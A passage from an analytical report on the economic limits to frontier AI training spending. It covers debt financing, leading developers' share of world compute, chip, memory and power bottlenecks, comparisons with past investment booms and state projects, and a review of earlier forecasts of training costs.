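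Lending was still going on at the end of November. CoreWeave was marketing a $4.3 billion loan tied to a contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). MUFG, one of the two banks arranging the loan, was among those 董 had listed as growing more cautious.

Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for Anthropic, which raised $118 billion in the same month. It is less certain for the smaller companies that build and own data centres. Developers depend on those companies, so tighter credit could delay a training run in 2028 even if the developer had plenty of cash. Developers and hyperscalers would most likely respond by putting more of their own money into construction.

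### Losses that would arrive together

A disappointing year for AI revenue would affect most of these investors at once. Anthropic or OpenAI would struggle to pay rent, the chips behind the loans would lose value, and the suppliers that guaranteed the loans would be selling fewer chips. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support all the financing. Lenders that backed many projects to spread their risk might find that nearly all the projects relied on the same two tenants.

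Officials began to warn about this in 2025. That October, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and valuations looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. In December it added that lenders would share the losses as AI companies borrowed more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned in October that technology shares could fall abruptly if AI failed to meet expectations. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a wider financial crisis was less likely because companies were not paying for the boom with debt.

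That reassurance is weaker now, because new debt had reached 32% of hyperscaler capex by mid-2026. US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said around September 2026 that bond sales by large technology companies were crowding out other borrowing and helping to push up Treasury yields. Higher yields would also raise the cost of AI projects, because lenders price risky loans by adding a margin to those yields.

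None of these warnings is a forecast that training budgets will fall. A crash would stop many new data centres from being built, but those already built would remain, and their owners would be desperate for tenants. A developer with Anthropic's cash could then rent computing for a large training run cheaply, though one that relied on raising money every few months might not survive the crash.

### The size of capital pools

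A simpler study of the limits of outside finance, posted on the LessWrong forum in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI had received $62 billion from investors, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $22 billion, and that these totals were growing 2.2×, 3.5× and 3.3× a year. It extended these trends and compared them with the world's main pools of capital. The table uses the study's growth rates to estimate when the three companies' combined total would pass each pool.

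| Pool | Size in the study | Date the total would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| US venture capital | $1.2 trillion | late 2027 |
| Sovereign wealth funds | $14.3 trillion | early 2030 |
| US bond market | $58.2 trillion | spring 2031 |
| US stock market | $62.2 trillion | spring 2031 |
| All global wealth | about $500 trillion | early 2033 |

So far, fundraising has kept up with the trend or exceeded it. By November 2026 Anthropic had raised about $250 billion, nearly twice what the trend implied for that date and close to what it implied for July 2027. OpenAI has raised about $184 billion, including $122 billion in its March round, compared with the $177 billion implied by the trend. xAI's total is no longer comparable because the company is now part of SpaceX, whose listing also paid for rockets and satellites.

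The dates are poor estimates of when the money will run out. A developer can move from one pool to the next, as Anthropic did when it went from private investors to the stock market. Its $118 billion was a tenth of all US venture capital but only 0.2% of the US stock market. The pools also change size. Anthropic's shares, worth about $1.5 trillion, are now part of the stock market that the study treated as fixed. And the money a developer spends goes to Broadcom, builders and employees, and some of it returns to savings that investors can lend again.

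A pool's size also overstates what is available for other reasons. Nearly all of the money is already in other companies' shares, government bonds and so on, so AI companies have to attract new savings or persuade investors to sell something else. Investors also avoid putting too much into one industry. The $160 billion of hyperscaler bonds equals less than 0.3% of the US bond market, yet the extra interest investors demand on such bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.04 percentage points for investment-grade bonds in general. That increase costs only $0.4 billion a year on $160 billion, but it shows that borrowing gets more expensive long before a pool is used up.

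The returns investors expect are a tighter limit than the size of their savings. If the three companies stayed on the study's trend until July 2030, they would have raised about $23 trillion from investors. A 10% return on that would require $2.3 trillion of profit a year, more than ten times the revenue of the whole generative AI industry in August 2026.

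## How much of the world's AI compute frontier developers can take

A developer can train only on chips that are running, however it raises its money. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of them, and the five leading developers probably used less than half. The leaders' compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for some years, as they take a larger share of it. Once there is little left to take, their compute can grow only as fast as supply does.

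A single training run needs only a small part of the world's AI compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year, which would put about 42 million H100-equivalents in operation by the end of 2026. A run that filled Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would use less than 4% of that total. World supply therefore limits the largest runs mainly through how much of it one developer can get and put in one place.

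### Who used the compute at the end of 2025

The world's total AI compute can be estimated from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mostly from company revenue and analysts' reports. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts each chip by the number of 8-bit operations it can perform, relative to an H100. By the end of 2025, the total delivered was about 20 million H100-equivalents. New chips take time to install, so 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

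In September 2026 Epoch AI published new estimates for the five developers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
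| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

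Anthropic's figure relies on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI sent to investors. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo described Anthropic as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve", so OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number. Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's that year, which suggests an even lower number. But Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

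The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the weakest, because both labs share chips with a parent company that has many other uses for them. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and it has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part as

3.4 million × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) = 1.6 million

where 35% is DeepMind's share of the cloud half and 57% its share of the internal half. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the frontier lab gets about half of the company's chips and systems for recommending posts and advertisements use the rest, but it admits that this split is "vibe-sy".

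These guesses have a fairly small effect on the total. If DeepMind and Meta were both at the top of their ranges, the five developers would have 7.7 million H100-equivalents, or 48% of 16 million. A longer installation time would matter slightly more. If only 12 million chips were running, the five medians would add up to 51% of them, or somewhat less because Google and Meta would also have fewer chips running. The five developers' share is therefore probably under half, but in some cases only narrowly.

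### How long the headroom lasts

If a group of developers grows faster than the world total, its share after t years is

starting share × (developers' yearly growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. The table adds cases that use the more recent figure of 2.6× a year for world growth.

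| Developers | Their growth | World growth | Share doubles after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, starting at 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Two, starting at 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Two, starting at 20% | 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| Five, starting at 38% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

The headroom could therefore run out in 2027 or last well into the 2030s. For it to run out in 2027, all five developers would have to quadruple their compute every year, and only OpenAI has published figures that show growth like that.

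Estimates for 2026 suggest that the two leaders' share is rising quickly. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2026, Dylan Patel estimated OpenAI and Anthropic's share of new capacity at about 30% in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. The next table adds these amounts to a starting point of 18 gigawatts, which is what 16 million H100-equivalents would draw if they were as efficient as OpenAI's chips.

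| End of year | World | OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 GW | 3.3 GW | 18% |
| 2026 | 48 GW | 12 GW | 26% |
| 2027 | 98 GW | 35 GW | 36% |

On these figures, their share doubles in two years. Each company would have about 18% at the end of 2027, which fits the 15–20% that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 for the two or three largest developers. Patel thinks the two companies will control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028. To hold half of all capacity by then, they would have to take about 70% of the gigawatts added in 2028. The required share would be somewhat lower if measured in computing power, because newer chips do more per watt.

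The companies' own plans point to a slower rise. OpenAI forecast internally that it would have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI reads as perhaps 12, and the chart of Anthropic's capacity that Parekh published shows 9.5. Together that is 22% of Patel's world total. Kim reports that OpenAI also planned in its memo for 30 gigawatts by 2030. Under that plan, its power would grow about 1.7× a year and its computing perhaps 2.3×, slower than world supply is growing now. OpenAI wrote the memo before many of its recent contracts, so the plan is probably out of date. Still, the two companies seem more likely to have about a quarter to a third of the world total at the end of 2027 than half.

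Other owners may also refuse to give up their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five US hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta need much of theirs for their own labs and advertising. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* argues that Microsoft can earn as much per megawatt as OpenAI does, because it has full access to OpenAI's models, pays none of the training costs and stopped sharing the revenue in April 2026. About 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and US developers are unlikely to rent much of it.

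Long contracts tie up much of the remaining compute. A developer can sometimes buy out the current user, as Anthropic did with SpaceX, partly because it could pay more for the chips than SpaceX could earn from them. Companies with successful products would want a higher price.

### Growth after the headroom is gone

Suppose the leading developers hold as much of the world's compute as they can get. For their computing to keep growing 4× a year, the world total has to grow 4× a year too, and so does the amount of new computing that chipmakers deliver. Each year's new computing is capex multiplied by the computing a dollar buys, so

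required growth in capex = 4 ÷ yearly gain in performance per dollar

Performance per dollar has recently improved 1.49× a year, so capex would have to grow 2.7× a year. If performance per dollar instead improved 1.3× a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, capex would have to grow 3.1× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, growth of 2.7× a year would take capex to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The analysts' forecasts described earlier show hyperscaler capex staying roughly flat from 2028.

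On the recent capex trend, new compute would grow only about 2.5× a year. If capex stopped growing after 2027, the world's total compute would still grow about 1.9× in 2028 and 1.7× in 2029, ignoring chips that wear out. This is because chips would keep improving and each year's purchases would add to those already running. A developer's compute would grow at the same rate if its share of the total stayed constant.

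### Memory, packaging, power and time

Capex buys computing at these rates only if suppliers can deliver. Epoch AI found that chip production in 2025 depended on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and on advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. The processors themselves were not the bottleneck that year.

High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of AI chips' component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But at least one supplier has since obtained much more memory and packaging. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are faster, the combined computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025. It is unclear how much of the extra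 memory and packaging came from new factories and how much came from other chip designers' share of the existing supply.

Total chip output is growing at a steady rate of about 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, appear in its sales.

Counting only operations may understate the growth in useful supply. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and connections between chips, rose 4.6× in the same year that raw computing power rose 2.6×. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on generating text, so a shift towards it would let developers get more training out of the same number of H100-equivalents.

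Later in the decade, the limit could move to the machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, and Patel expects it to make about 100 a year by 2030. It depends on mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which only recently accepted that it would need to supply enough for that many machines. The financial case for expanding faster is strong. Patel's interviewer estimated that about $6 billion of chip factories and equipment can produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt of inference. Patel agrees that more money would eventually bring more machines, but he thinks demand from AI companies takes years to reach suppliers several steps down the chain.

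The shortage of power is mainly a shortage of sites where data centers can connect to it. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI notes in its study of Anthropic's expansion that an empty plot of land lacks a large power connection, finished grid work, permits, equipment and a construction team. That is partly why Anthropic's five sites came from several developers.

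Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States have been delayed or cancelled, partly because of shortages of electrical parts. Its description of construction slowing "to a trickle" is hard to reconcile with capacity growing 2.6× in a year. Companies announce many more projects than they expect to finish, so the reports are better evidence that plans for 2027 and 2028 will be delayed than that growth has stopped.

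Construction time sets the firmest limit for the next two years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so one started in December 2026 will open around the beginning of 2029. Nearly all the large sites available for a training run in 2028 must therefore already be under construction. The largest of these that Epoch AI lists is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times the current record.

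### More money for the same chips

When supply is fixed for a year or two, extra money mostly raises the price. If developers double their spending but only 30% more computing is available, each unit costs about 54% more. A developer that doubles its spending then gets 30% more computing, and one that keeps its budget constant gets 35% less.

This happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the 30% rise in chip rental prices early in the year. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. By late November a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A similar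 chip had cost about $3.30 an hour in August 2025, but on a three-year contract, so only part of the difference is a rise in the market price. There are also signs that the pressure on prices is easing. The rental price of the newer B300 fell 5.7% in the same week, and The Information's headline about unsold servers followed a few days later.

Patel puts the current price of compute at $10–15 million a year per megawatt. He says almost anyone can make money at that price by renting chips and running a free Chinese model on them. To get 70% of the world's compute in 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid all of these users, which he thinks would take $25–50 million a year per megawatt. The last column of the table applies his prices to the same training run.

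| Price per megawatt-year | Situation | Cost of a three-month run on one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $10–15 million | 2026 | $2.5–3.8 billion |
| $25 million | Low end of Patel's range for 2028 | $6.3 billion |
| $50 million | High end | $12.5 billion |

The run uses the same chips and the same number of FLOP in every row. A shortage could therefore hold training compute down while the cost of the largest run kept rising. Someone who inferred that run's size from its cost would overestimate its size by a factor of up to five. Forecasting costs from the supply of chips at today's prices would underestimate them.

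The revenue developers can earn from the chips puts some limit on the price. At $50 million per megawatt, Anthropic's best inference revenue so far would only cover the cost of the chips, leaving nothing for research. Patel's higher prices depend on better models bringing in $100 million or more. Developers might not earn that much if they withhold their best models, whether for safety reasons or because regulators require it, since customers could then get nearly the same quality from cheaper rivals.

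Price rises also affect developers unevenly. A company that signed a five-year lease in 2026 keeps paying the 2026 rate for those chips, while a rival that leases capacity in 2028 pays the higher 2028 rate. Two training runs of the same size could therefore differ in cost by several billion dollars, mostly because the developers signed their contracts at different times.

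## How large past investment booms and state projects became

Earlier investment booms peaked at anywhere from about 1% to 7% of national output (gross domestic product, or GDP). This wide range gives only weak support to the idea that AI spending will stop growing once it reaches a certain share of GDP, such as the share at which earlier booms stopped. Some people expect such a limit because data centres compete with houses, factories and roads for workers, materials and savings.

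### AI spending as a share of output

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, divide the worldwide capex of the five hyperscalers by US GDP. This ratio was 0.6% in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, and they forecast 2.4% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

The ratio is approximate because it includes data centres outside the United States and Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out smaller owners such as CoreWeave. The table shows how much the 2026 figure depends on the definition. It uses US output of $31.5 trillion, world output of $110 trillion and Epoch AI's assumption that about 70% of hyperscaler capex is in the United States.

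| Measure for 2026 | Share of output |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' worldwide capex, against US output | 2.4% |
| The same, minus the $155 billion a year they spent before the boom | 1.9% |
| Hyperscalers' capex inside the United States | 1.7% |
| Worldwide AI spending of $800 billion, against world output | 0.7% |

The research firm TS Lombard forecast the $800 billion and expects over 80% of it to be American, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). AskFuzz reports a similar figure from Goldman Sachs of 1.8% of US output for 2026, rising to 2.8% in 2028.

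The highest projection, from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), is that planned US data centres would cost an average of 3.6% of US output a year from 2025 to 2032. This assumes that companies complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which looks optimistic because many projects are already late.

### British railways in the 1840s

The Railway Mania is the best-documented private boom. Odlyzko studied it in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), using modern reconstructions of British output. The table is calculated from his data.

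| Year | Railway investment | Share of output | Share of all investment | Railway revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 17% | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 28% | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 43% | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 50% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 47% | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 41% | £1,890 |
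| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 28% | £1,918 |

Private individuals supplied nearly all the money, investing about 26% of one year's output from 1844 to 1849. The five hyperscalers' capex from 2024 to 2026 equals about 4% of one year's US output, so AI is still a much smaller boom by this measure. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, AI investment would reach about 29% over eight years.

Even at 7.3% of output, railway investment did not obviously leave the rest of the economy short of resources. Other investment doubled from £22 million in 1843 to £44 million in 1847, while wholesale prices rose 21%. Part of the increase in investment was a recovery from a depression, but it suggests that the British economy had not reached a hard physical limit.

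The boom ended because railways cost more and carried less traffic than expected. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, shows that share prices peaked in mid-1845, two years before construction spending did. Investors had bought shares with a small deposit and owed the rest as building went on. Companies also preferred to finish lines that would earn little, since abandoned lines would earn nothing. AI developers and hyperscalers have signed long contracts too, so their spending could keep rising for some time after investors lose confidence.

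By 1850, annual railway revenue, before running costs, was only 5% of the capital invested. Many shareholders were ruined, but the lines remained useful. Revenue doubled over the next ten years, and the network eventually grew to about three times its 1850 length.

An earlier railway boom turned out well for investors. Investment peaked at about 2% of output in the late 1830s. Share prices fell early on, but by 1843 and 1844 the lines were paying more than government bonds. Odlyzko argues that this success misled the investors of the 1840s.

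### American railways and telecommunications

US railway investment averaged about 2.4% of output between 1865 and 1890, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. It swung widely around that average, in what *Long Cycles* (Ulmer, 1954) calls "towering waves". Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that railway spending was 6% of output in the late 1800s. The investor Tunguz also gives 6%, as a peak reached in 1870. Output estimates for that period are rough, so the true peak could be higher or lower by a percentage point or more.

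Much of the money for American railways came from Europe, and the US government helped with land grants and loans. According to Fortune, war between France and Prussia in 1870 disrupted European markets for two years, just as scandals were damaging the railways' reputation. The Rothschilds would then underwrite American railway bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would never have approved. In 1873 the bank of Jay Cooke, a leading railway financier, failed. More than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*).

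The telecommunications boom was much smaller. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*, puts its peak at 1.2% of US output in 2000, while Wachter and Wachter give about 1.5%. Companies paid for it largely with debt and new shares. They laid far more fibre than customers needed, and the collapse helped cause a mild recession. The fibre carried later internet traffic.

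### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion over four years. The Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon, cost $25.8 billion between 1961 and 1972. Both totals come from Trend Reader's *Big Tech's AI Spend Just Eclipsed Apollo and Manhattan Combined* (2026).

Tunguz lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of US output and Apollo at 0.7%, but these figures are not comparable with the yearly shares above. The 0.9% appears to be the Manhattan Project's entire cost divided by output in 1945. If half the money was spent in the busiest year, the yearly peak was between 0.4% and 0.5%. The 0.7% appears to be the whole 1966 budget of NASA, the US space agency. Apollo's average yearly cost was about 0.3% of 1966 output, so its peak was probably between 0.3% and 0.7%. Apollo's total cost was about 3% of one year's output.

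| Case | Highest yearly share of output | Main source of money | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–50 | 7.3% | private individuals | traffic fell short and shares collapsed |
| US railways, 1865–90 | about 6% | American and European investors, with federal help | repeated waves, including the crash of 1873 |
| US telecommunications, 1996–2003 | 1.2–1.5% | company debt and shares | demand fell short and finance dried up |
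| Manhattan Project | 0.4–0.5% | US government | built the bomb |
| Apollo | 0.3–0.7% | US government | reached the Moon, then wound down |
| AI, five hyperscalers | 2.4% in 2026 | company cash, increasingly debt | still growing |

As a share of output, hyperscalers are spending at least three times as much as either state project did in its busiest year.

### No common ceiling

Other booms do not narrow the range. Slok puts the US housing boom at 6.6% of output in 2005. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom* that Japan's commercial property boom and Australia's mining boom were each more than five times as large, relative to output, as the rise in US AI investment up to 2025. They counted only data centres and factories for computer equipment as AI investment, and this came to about 1% of US output.

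AI spending has already reached the peak of the telecommunications boom as a share of output. If the limit is instead the peak of the British railway boom, hyperscalers could spend $2.3 trillion a year at today's US output, three times what they are spending in 2026. Their capex would reach that level in about two years if it kept growing 70% a year, but analysts expect it to level off at about half that amount.

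The booms stopped when investors changed their minds about future revenue or could no longer raise money. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, finds in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that canals, railways, electrification and the internet were all real breakthroughs that attracted more capital than their commercial returns could justify. In each case, investment fell and a recession followed.

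Competition helps explain why companies overinvest. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each company counts the customers it might win from rivals as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. In the model, AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. If this is right, spending can go well past the level that revenue justifies, so the maximum could be much higher than an estimate of sensible spending.

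### How AI differs

AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than railway track or fibre. Kedrosky, quoted by Willison, says "we aren’t building century-long infrastructure". Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment and the rest is buildings and power infrastructure. After a crash, the leftover chips would be useful for only a few years, and mainly the sites and their power connections would last.

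AI has also produced revenue sooner than British railways did. Generative AI's annual revenue in August 2026 was about 20% of hyperscalers' 2024 to 2026 spending on AI equipment and buildings, whereas the railways' annual revenue in 1850 was 5% of invested capital. But AI equipment has a shorter life, so it has to earn more each year, and AI revenue would have to nearly double to cover the equipment's cost.

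The largest buyers, the hyperscalers, also began with strong cash flow from other businesses, so they are less likely to stop spending suddenly. Google can use advertising profits to pay for idle chips, whereas a railway company had no other income if its line failed.

AI companies may also keep more of the value they create than railways and electric utilities did. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that those industries could not charge customers according to how much each customer gained. Utilities sold electricity to factories at regulated rates, whatever the factories did with it. AI developers face no price regulation of this kind, so they might support more investment than those industries could. But Anthropic, like the utilities, sells most of its output by the unit, and cheap Chinese models limit what it can charge.

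### From a share of output to one training run

To turn a share of output into a limit on one run, one has to follow the money down to a single developer:

largest run = output × AI capex share × yearly computing cost per dollar of capex × developer's share of computing × run's share of the developer's compute budget

In 2026, AI capex above the old baseline is $600 billion, or 1.9% of US output. The equipment bought since 2024 costs $217 billion a year to own and run, or 36 cents per dollar of that capex. If the leading developer uses 15% of the computing and puts 5% of its computing budget into its largest training run, that run costs about $1.6 billion, just below the $1.7–2.9 billion that cost trends suggest for December 2026.

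If capex stayed at the same share of output for about five years, the yearly cost of computing would rise to match yearly capex, because equipment bought in all five years would be in use. The next table assumes this has happened and keeps output at its 2026 level. Its last column is for a developer that uses all its R&D chips for one three-month training run.

| AI capex held at | AI capex per year | Largest run, 5% of budget | Largest run, 25% of budget |
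|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of output (telecommunications peak) | $0.4 trillion | $3 billion | $14 billion |
| 3.4% (hyperscaler forecast for 2027) | $1.1 trillion | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| 7.3% (British railway peak) | $2.3 trillion | $17 billion | $86 billion |

Even the lowest share would eventually pay for a run at least as expensive as today's largest. The highest ceiling allows a run about six times as expensive as the lowest does, only slightly more than the fivefold difference between the last two columns.

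A single training run costs far less than these totals because several developers share the computing, and each uses most of its share for customers and experiments. A $2.9 billion run is less than 0.01% of US output. Private investors have paid for single projects that were far larger relative to output. Odlyzko estimates that the London and Birmingham Railway cost about 1% of British output in the 1830s, spread over five years of construction. The same share of US output today is $315 billion, more than 100 times the cost of the run.

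### Whether governments could pay

A government might fund a training run that investors would reject if it wanted military or scientific results that a developer could not sell. A large country could afford it. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at roughly 0.4% of US output, and the same share today would be about $126 billion a year, enough to buy three one-gigawatt data centres outright.

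Governments have spent much larger shares of output in wartime. Tunguz puts US spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of output in 1944. In 1814, during its war with Napoleon, Britain's government spent £107 million, when the country's output was about £300 million. It borrowed a third of the money. Supporters of the Railway Mania later cited this spending as evidence that the country could afford their plans.

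Actual proposals for state funding of AI have been much more modest. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested a government guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure. Brookings reports that she was quickly criticised and then restated the idea as the private sector and government each "playing their part". According to vedanjanam's *Financed Like Utilities*, the US government also holds 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which it bought with $8.9 billion of grants it had not yet paid out. That sum is about three times the high estimate for the cost of the largest training run in 2026, so a government could pay for a run of today's size without a programme on the scale of Apollo. But neither the suggested guarantee nor the Intel stake was a plan to pay for a training run.

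State money would matter most after a crash, when private investors had withdrawn and chips were cheap. During a chip shortage, state spending would mostly divert chips from other users. But political support might be weakest after a crash, as it was for American railways in the 1870s.

### If AI makes the economy grow faster

The main objection to any spending ceiling based on output is that AI could raise output, so spending could grow without taking a larger share of it. Wachter and Wachter try to estimate how much growth investors expect by asking how productive AI would have to become to justify the hyperscalers' investment. In their model, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030, depending on whether further breakthroughs follow.

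An economy 58% larger would raise a ceiling set at a fixed share of the economy by 58%. That is a large change in four years, but hyperscaler capex rose by more than that in 2026 alone. If capex kept rising at its recent rate, faster economic growth through 2030 would not much delay when it reaches the ceiling. The share itself could also rise, because AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030 in the same scenarios, and investors would probably accept much higher AI spending in an industry that large.

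This method is weak because it assumes that companies invest only when they expect at least to break even, and that their expectations are sound. The same reasoning in 1847 would have implied high future revenue for British railways, just as their revenue per mile was falling. If competition is pushing AI investment to 1.5 times the efficient level, the growth implied by that investment is also too high.

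According to BIS, growth could disappoint in two ways even if AI keeps improving. Tasks that still need people could hold back everything that depends on them. Automation could also move income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend less of it, leaving companies with too few customers to justify more investment. In that case, growth rises at first and later falls below its old trend, so the economy could end up smaller than it would have been without AI, as could any spending ceiling set as a fixed share of it.

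Fast growth would also make capital more expensive. Wachter and Wachter estimate that interest rates on safe assets would rise by about half a percentage point, and that investors would want about another three points to hold shares because the outcomes are so uncertain. Developers could then raise more money in total, but would have to promise investors a higher return.

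## How training spending has been forecast and how the forecasts fared

Since 2018, people have forecast training spending by extending trends in compute or cost, judging how much a rich company or government would pay, working out what the industry could finance, and modelling the returns to automation. Some of their forecasts of spending on the largest training run have been too high and others too low. Since 2024, forecasts of revenue and capital spending have mostly been too low, in some cases by about half.

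### Extending the compute trend until the money runs out

OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. The largest runs at the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy. OpenAI expected cost to limit this growth eventually, but thought the growth could continue for several more years because the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware and companies could move chips from inference to training.

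Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford this growth:

years left = log₁₀(maximum spending ÷ present cost) × years for cost to rise tenfold

He put the present cost at $10 million, for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and the experiments behind it. Compute was growing tenfold in slightly under a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he estimated that costs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set a company's maximum at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. For the US government he used $200 billion, or 1% of output. Companies would then reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised chips could add another three or four years. (One step of the calculation inverts the growth rate. Correcting it brings the dates forward by three to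 six months.)

The trend stopped long before any of these dates. GPT-3, in 2020, used less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas tenfold yearly growth would have meant about 400 times as much. GPT-3 cost roughly $2 million to train, one ten-thousandth of Carey's limit for a company, so the trend can't have stopped because companies couldn't afford larger models. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, which probably explains part of the pause.

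Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) correctly argued that training compute could not keep growing at OpenAI's rate for long. If it had, the largest run in September 2026 would have needed about 10^32 FLOP. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is now about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month. This is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, but it implies average growth of only 2.6× a year since AlphaGo Zero.

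Carey presented his limits as upper bounds, and no known run has come near them. But his limit for companies now looks too low. Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote, spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That covers far more than one run, but it is twice what Carey thought the richest technology companies could spend on an experiment.

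### Assumed willingness to spend

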